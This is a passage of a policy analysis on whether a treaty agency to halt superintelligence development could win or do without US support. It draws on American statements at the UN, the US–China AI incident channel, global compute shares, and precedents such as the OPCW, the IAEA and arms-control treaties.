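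Russia was also unenthusiastic. Its representative said states should decide on controls at the national level. A year earlier, according to the UN transcript of that debate, Russia had questioned whether AI in general belonged within the Council's mandate. If the Council tried to create a halt agency, the United States might not be the only permanent member to veto it.

### What American officials have rejected

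Kratsios had set out the administration's view more fully at the Council in September 2025, when he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. "International bodies" covers far more than the UN, including a stand-alone treaty organization. "Centralized control" is a narrower term, and it describes the ISIA draft, which uses majority votes, better than the coalition draft, which gives the United States a veto.

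Kratsios wanted to rely instead on the sovereignty of nations and "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", which leaves room for agreements between governments. But he also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said hinder progress. An administration that does not believe in the danger has little reason to accept a halt, whether the UN or another body runs it.

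Trump went further in his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, Borenstein reported. Trump had decided to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the remark covers all AI, not just machines smarter than people. He ridiculed warnings about AI by comparing them with warnings about climate change, and said that the same people were behind both. In the same week, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of other governments, including China's.

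"Globalist" is a vague word, and a hostile speaker could apply it to any of the draft treaties. It would less obviously apply to a deal that Trump himself had negotiated with Xi Jinping. A speech to the General Assembly is also partly a performance for voters at home, so the label is weaker evidence than the administration's actions.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, spoke in Washington at the summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperates on AI supply chains. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and asked them to treat it as an opportunity. This is the most useful statement for distinguishing an objection to the UN from an objection to limits in general, because no UN body was involved.

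The administration has also resisted AI regulation at home. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers only to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to the government. That threshold was a hundred times the ceiling in the draft halt treaties. In December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI.

### What Washington has accepted

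The Trump administration does not reject every form of international verification, or every role for the UN. In September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected centralized control, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and that he hoped the UN could "play a constructive role". The State Department told NBC News that it supported approaches to international AI governance that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence. However, Trump's proposal would use AI to verify limits on biological weapons, which the United States has already given up, and would place no limits on AI itself.

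The US agreement with China is more relevant. Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, immediately after Trump's UN speech. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and planned further talks on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Economic officials from both countries had already discussed sharing information about AI risks and warning each other of potential threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

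Within three days, the same president rejected a global scheme and accepted a bilateral one, which fits the two-country structure of the coalition draft much better than the fifteen-member council of the ISIA draft. But the incident channel doesn't require either country to stop training anything or to admit an inspector. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than two months later. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because they had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and the United States and China have no comparable negotiations on a halt.

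The federal government has also restricted American AI directly, making two of the country's most capable models unavailable worldwide for eighteen days in June 2026 (Rasser, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, 2026). Washington will therefore accept some loss to its own companies. However, restricting access to existing models is milder and easier to reverse than banning the training of new ones.

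| Event | Venue | American response | Would it have limited American AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation of the panel and dialogue, August 2025 | General Assembly | Let it pass by consensus | No |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | General Assembly | Voted against | No |
| Two models unavailable, June 2026 | United States | The government caused it | Yes, for eighteen days |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | Pax Silica | Presented it and argued against restriction | No |
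| Briefing on advanced AI, September 2026 | Security Council | Took part and rejected global governance | No |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Talks with China | Agreed | No |

American officials warned against restriction at their own summit, so they object to more than the UN. But they do accept some limits, since they interfered with two leading models in June. The record best fits an administration that wants to decide for itself when to restrict AI and currently sees little need to. It will exchange information with a rival but distrusts any institution that could develop into a regulator.

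The table doesn't include a binding limit that China would also accept and that Washington could veto in practice, because the administration has not had to respond to one. It has refused weaker measures, so it is unlikely to accept such a limit. But a reciprocal deal with China differs from a UN panel, because only the deal would restrain the country that American officials most fear losing to.

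### The Manchester Compact

A British proposal may soon provide better evidence of whether Washington objects to the UN or to any international limit on AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

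The G20's members are nineteen countries, including China and the United States, plus the European Union and the African Union. It is not part of the UN, has no permanent staff, and decides by consensus. The compact would therefore avoid the UN's finances, its one-country-one-vote Assembly and the Security Council, while still including the countries that matter most for AI.

As of 5 December there was no known American reply to the proposal. Borenstein reported that Burnham had already told business leaders in September that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". Kratsios and Trump rejected something close to that in the same week. Choosing a forum outside the UN does not guarantee American attendance either, because the United States boycotted the G20's 2025 summit in South Africa. It is more invested in the group this year because it is hosting the summit, at Trump's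 golf club near Miami.

The US response to each part of the compact could show what it objects to. The United States has already agreed with China on a channel for incidents, so it might accept some disclosure. If it accepted disclosure and human oversight but refused independent checks, its main objection would be to outsiders examining American companies, and a halt agency would face that objection whether or not the UN hosted it. If it accepted independent checks through the G20 after opposing even a panel at the UN, the case for avoiding the UN would be much stronger.

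Refusing to sign the compact would be stronger evidence of Washington's position on a halt than signing it. The compact is a set of principles and would not stop anybody from building superintelligence, so a government could sign it and still reject a halt. But a government that would not endorse independent checks in principle is very unlikely to let foreign inspectors work in its data centres every day.

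### Congress and public opinion

Congress is more interested in limits on AI than the White House is. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The bills differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for eighteen months.

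The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the powers a halt would need. Evaluators already working inside American companies could later check compliance with a treaty limit, and other countries might trust an American promise more if it were backed by law. *A Narrow Path* recommends building national institutions first for similar reasons. But all three proposals leave the decision with American officials. Lawmakers could vote for any of them and still oppose an international agency, since a national regulator is compatible with Kratsios's insistence on sovereignty.

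Like the DEFUND Act, any bill that has not passed will lapse in January. Trump could veto one that did pass, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him.

Opinion polls suggest that the public is more cautious than the administration. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that 64% of American adults wanted superintelligence either delayed until it was proven safe and controllable or never developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Gallup found in the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development.

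These results are encouraging for advocates of a halt, although the first comes from an organization with a strong interest in the answer. Neither poll asked about an international agency. People who want superintelligence to wait may still dislike foreign inspectors, surveillance of computer chips or the loss of an American lead over China. The polls also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

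### What another president could change

The American position has already shifted considerably with a change of president. In March 2024 the Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which 120 states co-sponsored and all 193 members adopted by consensus. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI that December. In his statement there, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance. Nine months later, Kratsios rejected control by international bodies in the same Council.

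This shows that American hostility to the UN's work on AI is not permanent, but it doesn't show that a Democratic president would support a halt. The 2024 resolution encouraged countries to make civilian AI safe and trustworthy and to spread its benefits to poorer countries. It was not binding and set up no inspections. Biden's officials also wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and restricted chip exports partly for that reason.

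The next president takes office on 20 January 2029, three weeks before the first members of the UN panel finish their terms. A new administration could drop the American objection to the panel immediately, with almost no political risk. Joining a halt treaty would be much harder. Two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, or 67 if all attend, so it would need support from both parties. A president could try to avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president could abandon it more easily than a treaty.

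## Could a halt hold without the United States?

A halt would probably fail without the United States. The WHO and UNESCO kept working after the United States left, but a halt agency could do the same and still not prevent superintelligence, because a single capable developer could build it. The United States has most of the leading developers and nearly three-quarters of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022. Other countries control machines and factories that American companies need, but Washington could retaliate severely if they used that control to stop American AI.

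### The American share of computing

The danger posed by a country outside the halt depends partly on its hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It suggests that economic pressure or the threat of force might contain a few states that refuse inspection, but that a large stock of untracked chips in those states could make tracking infeasible.

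The United States has by far the largest stock of AI compute. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI. The American share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which uses the same data. An agency that included every country except the United States and China could therefore oversee only about 18% of the compute added since 2022, or about 28% if China joined.

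Chinese sources give a narrower gap. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese engineer who puts the American share of that capacity at 46% and China's at 21%. Those figures cover all computing, not just AI chips, so they are a poor guide to who could train an advanced model. Smuggling makes China's total uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

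The largest sites are also mostly American. Only three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres, built or under construction, are in China, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

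A small fraction of the American stock of AI chips could exceed the draft treaties' limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Liang reports that the sixty sites have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million and an American stock of roughly 30 million. One per cent of the American chips, running at full speed, could reach the limit in about an hour.

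American research would also weaken the halt inside the member countries, because better algorithms would spread and reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the faster rate, the agency would have to lower its compute ceiling by a factor of 100 in less than fourteen months to keep blocking the same models.

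Finished models spread even more easily than methods. A developer may need 10,000 or more chips to train an advanced model, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If an American company released a dangerous model, or thieves stole one, the agency would have to search for copies worldwide.

### How much time a partial halt would buy

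Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without wider enforcement, they estimated that others would catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and the additional time needed to reach superintelligence is unknown.

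The six-month estimate now looks too long. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long downloadable models take to match the earlier scores of the best closed ones. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. At its launch in October, Kimi scored 55 on one widely used index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

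These gaps are between released models, so they miss anything a laboratory keeps to itself. They also measure how fast Chinese developers advance when they can study American rivals' products, copy their methods and train on their models' answers. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones would have to find the next advance themselves, with far fewer chips. They might reach today's frontier in three or four months and then slow down.

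None of these measurements directly tests the second estimate, because they do not show how far the best developer outside the two countries lags behind. But that estimate of a couple of years may also be too long now. A laboratory in a third country no longer has to train a model from scratch to get near the frontier, since it can download Kimi and build on it.

Both estimates assume that the United States has stopped. If everyone else stopped and the United States continued, the most advanced developers would have no one to catch up with, so the halt would not directly delay them. It might still slow them indirectly, because American officials often justify speed by the need to stay ahead of China, and a verified Chinese halt would remove much of that justification. However, American companies also compete with one another, and some officials might see a halt abroad as a chance to make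 the American lead permanent.

### Could chip suppliers force Washington to join?

The strongest argument that a halt could hold without the United States is that American companies can't make advanced chips alone. They need ASML's lithography machines to print the circuits, TSMC's factories, and fast memory. MIRI points out that two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate the market for that memory together with the American company Micron.

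One plan would have middle powers use this kind of leverage without waiting for either superpower. These are countries that could not win a race to superintelligence but have enough wealth or technology to influence those that might. Members would accept a verification system like the one in MIRI's drafts, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and stop buying AI services from them.

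The penalties would grow as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions and finally complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members could claim a right of self-defence, as under MIRI's drafts. All members would impose each penalty together, so that they shared the burden of any retaliation.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The European Union and India would together roughly meet both thresholds. That makes the plan easier to start than one that needs the United States and China, but the thresholds do not measure control over chips. The coalition could begin with the Netherlands but without Taiwan or South Korea, and its embargo would then be much weaker.

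American-led export controls have held back China's chip production, but the best Chinese AI models are only a few months behind American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. The United States would enter an embargo in a much stronger position than China did, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years those chips could do work that would take nine times as many chips today.

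Washington could respond by putting pressure on TSMC and ASML. American companies design most AI chips and supply software and tools that TSMC needs, and ASML makes a key part of its most advanced machines in California. In 2020 the United States used its control over such technology to make TSMC stop supplying Huawei. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Both suppliers have therefore mostly acted in line with American policy. Taiwan is especially unlikely to defy Washington because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

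The United States could also put pressure on members one at a time, as it did after the International Criminal Court opened in 2002. It persuaded about a hundred governments to promise not to hand Americans over to the court, and it cut military aid to some that refused. The middle-power plan accepts that members might defect under such pressure and suggests heavy penalties for those that do. But a government facing American tariffs or the loss of American protection might still choose to defect and take the coalition's penalties.

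Suppliers may also want something other than a halt. The research organization Forethought has described a deal in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to its best AI. To make the American promise credible, the middle powers could demand the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke it. Taiwan or the Netherlands would probably find such a deal easier to justify to voters than an embargo. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues more cautiously that middle powers should build their bargaining power without cutting valuable partnerships.

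Leverage over chip supplies could still help if an American government were already undecided about a halt. The suppliers could threaten an embargo, which would make continuing more expensive, and offer to lift it in return for American membership. This would probably fail against a determined government. The plan's own designers doubt that even full economic isolation would work once a superpower believed superintelligence was within reach. The leverage will also shrink as TSMC and others build more factories in the United States.

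### Three treaties that went ahead without Washington

Governments have banned or policed dangerous conduct without American membership before. The 1997 landmine treaty has about 160 parties, though the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. The treaty also influenced countries outside it, including the United States, where the Obama administration promised in 2014 to follow its main rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula.

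That influence was fragile. Trump reversed Obama's policy in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 but sent mines to Ukraine two years later. Since 2025, five members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, have left the treaty because they thought they might need mines themselves. The ban still achieved a lot, because it saves lives wherever it keeps a country from laying mines, whatever the United States does. A partial halt on superintelligence has no comparable benefit if the halt's advocates are right about the danger.

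The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The United States voted against its founding treaty in 1998, but the court opened four years later and now has more than 120 member countries. It has convicted several militia leaders, mainly from Africa, and in 2025 the Philippines handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte. Its warrants against Vladimir Putin and Benjamin Netanyahu have not led to arrests. The court has no police, so it relies on governments to make arrests, and they may not want to confront a powerful country. The United States has also imposed sanctions on the court's officials.

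A halt agency could borrow a rule from the International Criminal Court, which can prosecute crimes committed on a member's territory even if the suspect comes from a country that never joined. Under a similar rule, the agency could inspect American companies' data centres in Ireland or Japan if those countries were members. That could cover a lot of hardware, since five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and some of it is abroad. But the companies could move their most important training runs to the United States.

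The nuclear test ban is the closest precedent. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States signed it, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. China, India and several others of the 44 have not ratified it either, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, a preparatory commission in Vienna has built about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories to detect explosions and test the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

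The commission has also practised the inspections it cannot yet carry out. In 2014 it sent a team to Jordan to search a large area near the Dead Sea for signs of an imaginary nuclear test. If the treaty took effect, the commission would already have equipment, procedures and people who had used them.

However, the United States pays a large share of this network's costs and hosts dozens of its stations. Underground explosions are also easier to detect than AI training, because they send waves through the earth that stations in other countries can pick up. AI training produces no such signal. It uses a great deal of electricity, but so does a data centre that only runs existing models, which the treaty would allow.

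### What an agency could do before the United States joined

A halt agency could start in a similar way, with the ban postponed until the United States and China ratified. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from a Geneva foundation that works on technology and peace, similarly recommends developing shared tests of AI models and common formats for reporting incidents before any binding treaty. Stauffacher expects most countries to refuse binding limits unless they also get access to AI, so an early agency might need to offer members computing power or technical help.

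Tracking chips would be the easiest task. The agency could keep a register of chips in member countries and estimate how many go elsewhere. 何 explains that Epoch AI can already make such estimates from customs records, because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips. With Taiwan's cooperation, the agency could get better records than outside researchers have. It could then report how fast the American stock of chips was growing, though not how the chips were being used.

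The agency could also train inspectors and test their methods in members' data centres. One team could hide a forbidden training run among permitted work while another tried to find it. These exercises would help with a problem Barnett considers important, which is how to distinguish training a model from using one without exposing everything else on the chips. If the methods worked, the US and Chinese governments would have better evidence that inspections could detect cheating without revealing commercial secrets.

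Without the United States, the agency could not examine the training runs most likely to produce superintelligence, or give China the assurance about American laboratories that it would want before stopping its own. It also could not use force against American data centres without risking war with a nuclear power. Barnett classes a state's refusal of inspections as reversible, but the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Preparation would therefore be useful only if the United States joined before one of its laboratories trained such a model.

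## Have treaty organizations outside the UN kept American support better?

Organizations outside the UN have not clearly kept American support better than UN agencies. The January 2026 memorandum lists more non-UN bodies than UN ones, and the United States has also left arms treaties that had no agency. It has stayed in the IAEA and the OPCW, though it once suspended participation in the IAEA and forced out the first head of the OPCW. One clear legal difference is that American law cuts off money to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a state. Otherwise, American control over an organization's decisions predicts support better than whether the organization is part of the UN.

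### The non-UN half of the January 2026 memorandum

Of the 35 non-UN bodies listed in the Federal Register, eleven deal with climate, energy or the environment, seven with security, and four with raw materials such as cotton and timber. The security bodies include an agreement against piracy in Asia and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which the United States helped found in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work. The list also includes IRENA, the stand-alone agency for renewable energy.

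Galbraith notes on Verfassungsblog that many of the 35 are informal groups not created by treaty. The administration gave the same general reason for leaving all 66 bodies, calling them "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful" or a threat to American sovereignty.

The exits continued after the memorandum. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, a Council of Europe body that checks whether its members meet anti-corruption standards. Only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). A week earlier, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had reported that the United States would not invite it to observe the November elections, a sharp break from past practice.

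Neither European organization belongs to the UN, and both examine how American institutions work. The United States' treatment of them is a worse sign for a halt agency than its exit from a timber organization, because the agency's inspectors would also be outsiders examining the country.

### Why the raw counts mislead

Comparing the 35 non-UN exits with the 31 UN ones means little without knowing how many bodies of each kind the United States belonged to. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) count about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations with American membership. They define a formal organization as one created by treaty, with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. They find only a handful of these on the memorandum's list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the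 International Lead and Zinc Study Group.

"A handful" looks somewhat low. IRENA, the Pacific environment programme and several others on the list also have treaties, members and secretariats, so a generous count would be about a dozen.

At the start of 2025 the United States belonged to thirteen of the fifteen UN specialized agencies, and it has since left or given notice to two of them (15%). If about 17 of its 90 memberships were in the UN, its specialized agencies and UN-related organizations, about 73 were elsewhere. If it left five to twelve of those, the rate would be 7% to 16%. One more exit would raise the rate for specialized agencies to 23%, so this rough comparison can't show that either kind of organization is safer from US withdrawal.

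UN-related organizations appear to have the best record of keeping the United States as a member. It has not left the IAEA, the OPCW, the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the test-ban commission, but this is a very small group.

Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* counts 160 international organizations that received American money in 2023. The United States has now left 22 of them, or 14%, but those 22 received only 4% of the money. Most of that 4% went to two UN agencies, the WHO and UNESCO, and the other 20 organizations together received less than 1% of the total. The United States also kept its membership of other UN agencies that received far more.

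Membership is a weak measure of support. The Center for Global Development found that American commitments to the ten organizations receiving the most, excluding NATO, fell from about $11.1 billion in the 2023 financial year to $4.3 billion in 2025, even though the United States stayed in most of them.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected data on 387 withdrawals, covering all countries from 1914 to 2022, and found no systematic link between an organization's authority and the chance that members leave it. Countries were no more likely to quit organizations with tough enforcement, which is somewhat encouraging for the designers of a strict agency. However, governments choose which organizations to join, so they may have stayed out of the strict ones they would later have wanted to leave.

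### How Washington has treated the closest analogues

Individual cases are more informative than the totals because few of the 35 bodies resemble a halt agency. For comparison, the table includes the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which are UN specialized agencies.

| Organization or treaty | Tie to the UN | American conduct | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRENA | None | Ordered an exit in January 2026 | General charge of waste, mismanagement or threats to sovereignty |
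| Group of States against Corruption | None | Gave notice in September 2026 | None specific to the group |
| OPCW | UN-related organization | Forced out its head in 2002; stayed and kept paying | Mismanagement and overreach by the head |
| IAEA | UN-related organization | Suspended participation and payments in 1982; returned in 1983 | The rejection of Israel's credentials |
| WTO | UN-related organization | Blocks appeal judges; has paid dues late | Judges exceeded their powers |
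| International Criminal Court | Independent, with a cooperation agreement | Never joined; sanctions its officials | Cases against Americans and Israelis |
| INF Treaty | None | Left in 2019 | Russian cheating |
| Open Skies Treaty | None | Left in 2020 | Russian limits on flights |
| New START | None | Let it expire in February 2026 | Trump wanted a new treaty |
| World Bank and IMF | Specialized agencies | Stayed and pressed for narrower work | They had strayed from their core tasks |

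### The OPCW and its first director

The OPCW was less than five years old when the United States tried to remove its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) reports that American diplomats began in January 2002 by quietly asking Brazil to arrange his departure. When that failed, the United States proposed a no-confidence motion against him in the OPCW's executive council. That motion also failed, so the United States turned to the full membership, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

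Washington accused Bustani of mismanaging the agency's money, threatening five states with inspections as punishment for their criticism, and offering inspectors for Iraq against members' wishes. Bustani blamed the money problems on an inadequate budget that the United States had imposed, and said Washington wanted "somebody more obedient". The agency could afford only 55% of the inspections it had planned for that year.

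An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. The United States paid 22% of the budget, so some governments may have voted for the dismissal to keep the inspections funded. In 2003 the ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set the dismissal aside, but the OPCW already had a new head.

The OPCW's separation from the UN gave Bustani no protection. A halt agency's director could face the same pressure, especially if inspectors reported a violation by an American company. Under the ISIA draft, the United States would need ten of the fifteen council votes to dismiss the director-general, and it might get them by threatening to stop funding the agency. Under the coalition draft, it would need China's consent, so a director whom only the United States wanted to remove would be safer.

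American support for the OPCW became steadier afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) shows that the United States paid between $17 million and $21 million a year for the 2018 to 2020 financial years. This included the cost of inspecting facilities in the United States, because the Chemical Weapons Convention makes states pay for inspections of their own weapons sites. In 2019 the United States also gave the OPCW $10.3 million in voluntary funding. Some dues arrived late, partly because of the same mismatch in financial years as at the UN.

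The United States also let OPCW inspectors monitor the destruction of its chemical weapons, which it completed in 2023. This shows that Washington can accept intrusive checks at home for decades, though in this case it had already decided that it did not need the weapons.

### The IAEA's lost year and late dues

In June 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq. At the IAEA's general conference in September 1982, opponents of Israel persuaded a majority to reject the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its payments and reduced its participation while it reconsidered its membership. Hans Blix, who then led the IAEA, told the UN General Assembly's *71st Plenary Meeting* (1982) that renewed American participation was "vitally important".

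The United States returned in 1983, after the IAEA confirmed that Israel was still a full member. The dispute nearly resumed at that year's conference. The meeting record includes a warning that the American delegation would withdraw and the United States would suspend its participation if the conference rejected Israel's credentials.

The quarrel had little to do with the quality of nuclear inspections. Blix hoped that UN members would agree on general rules for credentials, to save technical agencies from such controversies. A stand-alone halt agency with worldwide membership would also be vulnerable to them, because the same governments would attend its meetings and bring their quarrels. The coalition draft would be less vulnerable, since other parties would have no vote.

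The United States still values the IAEA's inspections, but its payments have become less reliable. It and China together owe 45% of the agency's annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. The EU reported that €124.2 million of the dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, was still unpaid when members reviewed that year's accounts. In another statement to the IAEA's board, the EU said it was alarmed that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some with the largest bills, had not yet paid.

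This weakens the case for a separate budget as protection against American non-payment, because the IAEA has the same two largest contributors as the UN, and they can pay it late too. A halt agency would probably depend on them at least as much.

### Arms treaties without an agency

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are the closest precedents for the coalition draft, because the two governments made decisions jointly and checked each other's compliance themselves.

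The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites until 2001. The United States left in August 2019 because it concluded that Russia was deploying a forbidden missile, a finding its NATO allies supported. American officials also complained that the treaty did not restrict China, which had built many missiles of this kind.

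The Open Skies Treaty let more than thirty countries in North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in November 2020, citing Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Several European allies accepted that Russia had broken the rules but wanted to keep the treaty, because they had fewer satellites and relied more on the flights.

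New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to eighteen inspections a year. The two governments paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States did not withdraw but let the treaty expire on 5 February 2026, at the end of the one five-year extension its text allowed.

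These treaties lasted a long time, the INF Treaty for more than thirty years. However, American control over decisions did not keep the United States in them. A veto can stop a treaty body from adding obligations, but it can't remove an existing limit that a later president considers harmful. The two American complaints about the INF Treaty would also arise easily under a halt. Washington might suspect China of a secret training run, or see a third country catching up outside the agreement.

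### Blocked judges at the WTO and sanctions on the Hague court

The United States has disabled part of the WTO without leaving it. The WTO's Appellate Body was set up to hear appeals in trade disputes, and any member can block the appointment of a judge because appointments require consensus. The Obama administration opposed two individual judges because it thought the body was exceeding its powers. The first Trump administration blocked all new appointments from 2017, and in December 2019 the body fell below the three judges it needed to hear a case. Romero and Patrick note in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?* (2026) that the Biden administration and the second Trump administration continued the blockade.

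The United States has stayed in the WTO but weakened the part that could enforce rules against it. A country that loses a trade case can now appeal to a court that cannot meet, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. The United States also fell behind on its dues and paused payments in early 2025 while it reviewed its support for international organizations.

The coalition draft's consensus rule would let either the United States or China disable the halt agency in the same way, for example by refusing to approve a new director.

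The United States has treated the International Criminal Court more harshly than it has treated any UN agency. Trump authorized sanctions in February 2025, and by the end of the year the administration had imposed them on eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any US assets these officials hold, bar them from entering the country, and forbid Americans to do business with them. The administration objects that the court claims power over citizens of the United States and Israel, which are not members. The court had investigated American conduct in Afghanistan and issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu.

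Biden lifted an earlier set of sanctions on the court in 2021, so this hostility also varies with the president. But a halt agency that inspected American companies' data centres abroad without American consent would claim a similar power. Its inspectors could lose access to American banks, software and cloud services, which they might need for their work.

### The laws on Palestinian membership

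The clearest legal difference between UN and non-UN bodies comes from two laws that Congress passed to discourage international organizations from recognizing Palestine as a state. Kontorovich (2018), in *Palestinian Membership in UN Agencies*, quotes both:

- The 1990 law bans American funding for the UN, or any specialized agency, that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization "the same standing as member states".
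- The 1994 law bans contributions to any "affiliated organization of the United Nations" that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognized attributes of statehood.

UNESCO admitted Palestine in October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. The Obama administration stopped American contributions later the same day, PBS reported. They were worth about $80 million a year. The administration opposed the admission but did not want to stop paying. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Palestine and UNESCO* explains that the 1990 law did not let the president waive the ban on national security grounds.

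Obama asked Congress for a waiver but did not get one. More than eleven years after the vote, Congress allowed the president to lift the ban for UNESCO if doing so served the national interest. The Biden administration used the waiver in May 2023, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023), which objected to the decision.

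Palestine joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2018 and became a member of the OPCW on 16 June (OPCW, *State of Palestine Joins the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2018). Two days later the United States declared that Palestine was not a state and could not join, and that it would not consider itself in a treaty relationship with Palestine (United Nations, *Depositary Notification C.N.295.2018.TREATIES-XXVI.3*, 2018). The Jordan Times' *US weighs UN funding cuts after Palestinians join agencies* reported that an American official had said Washington would review its funding. Yet Congressional Research Service figures show that the United States kept paying its full 22% share in 2019 and 2020.

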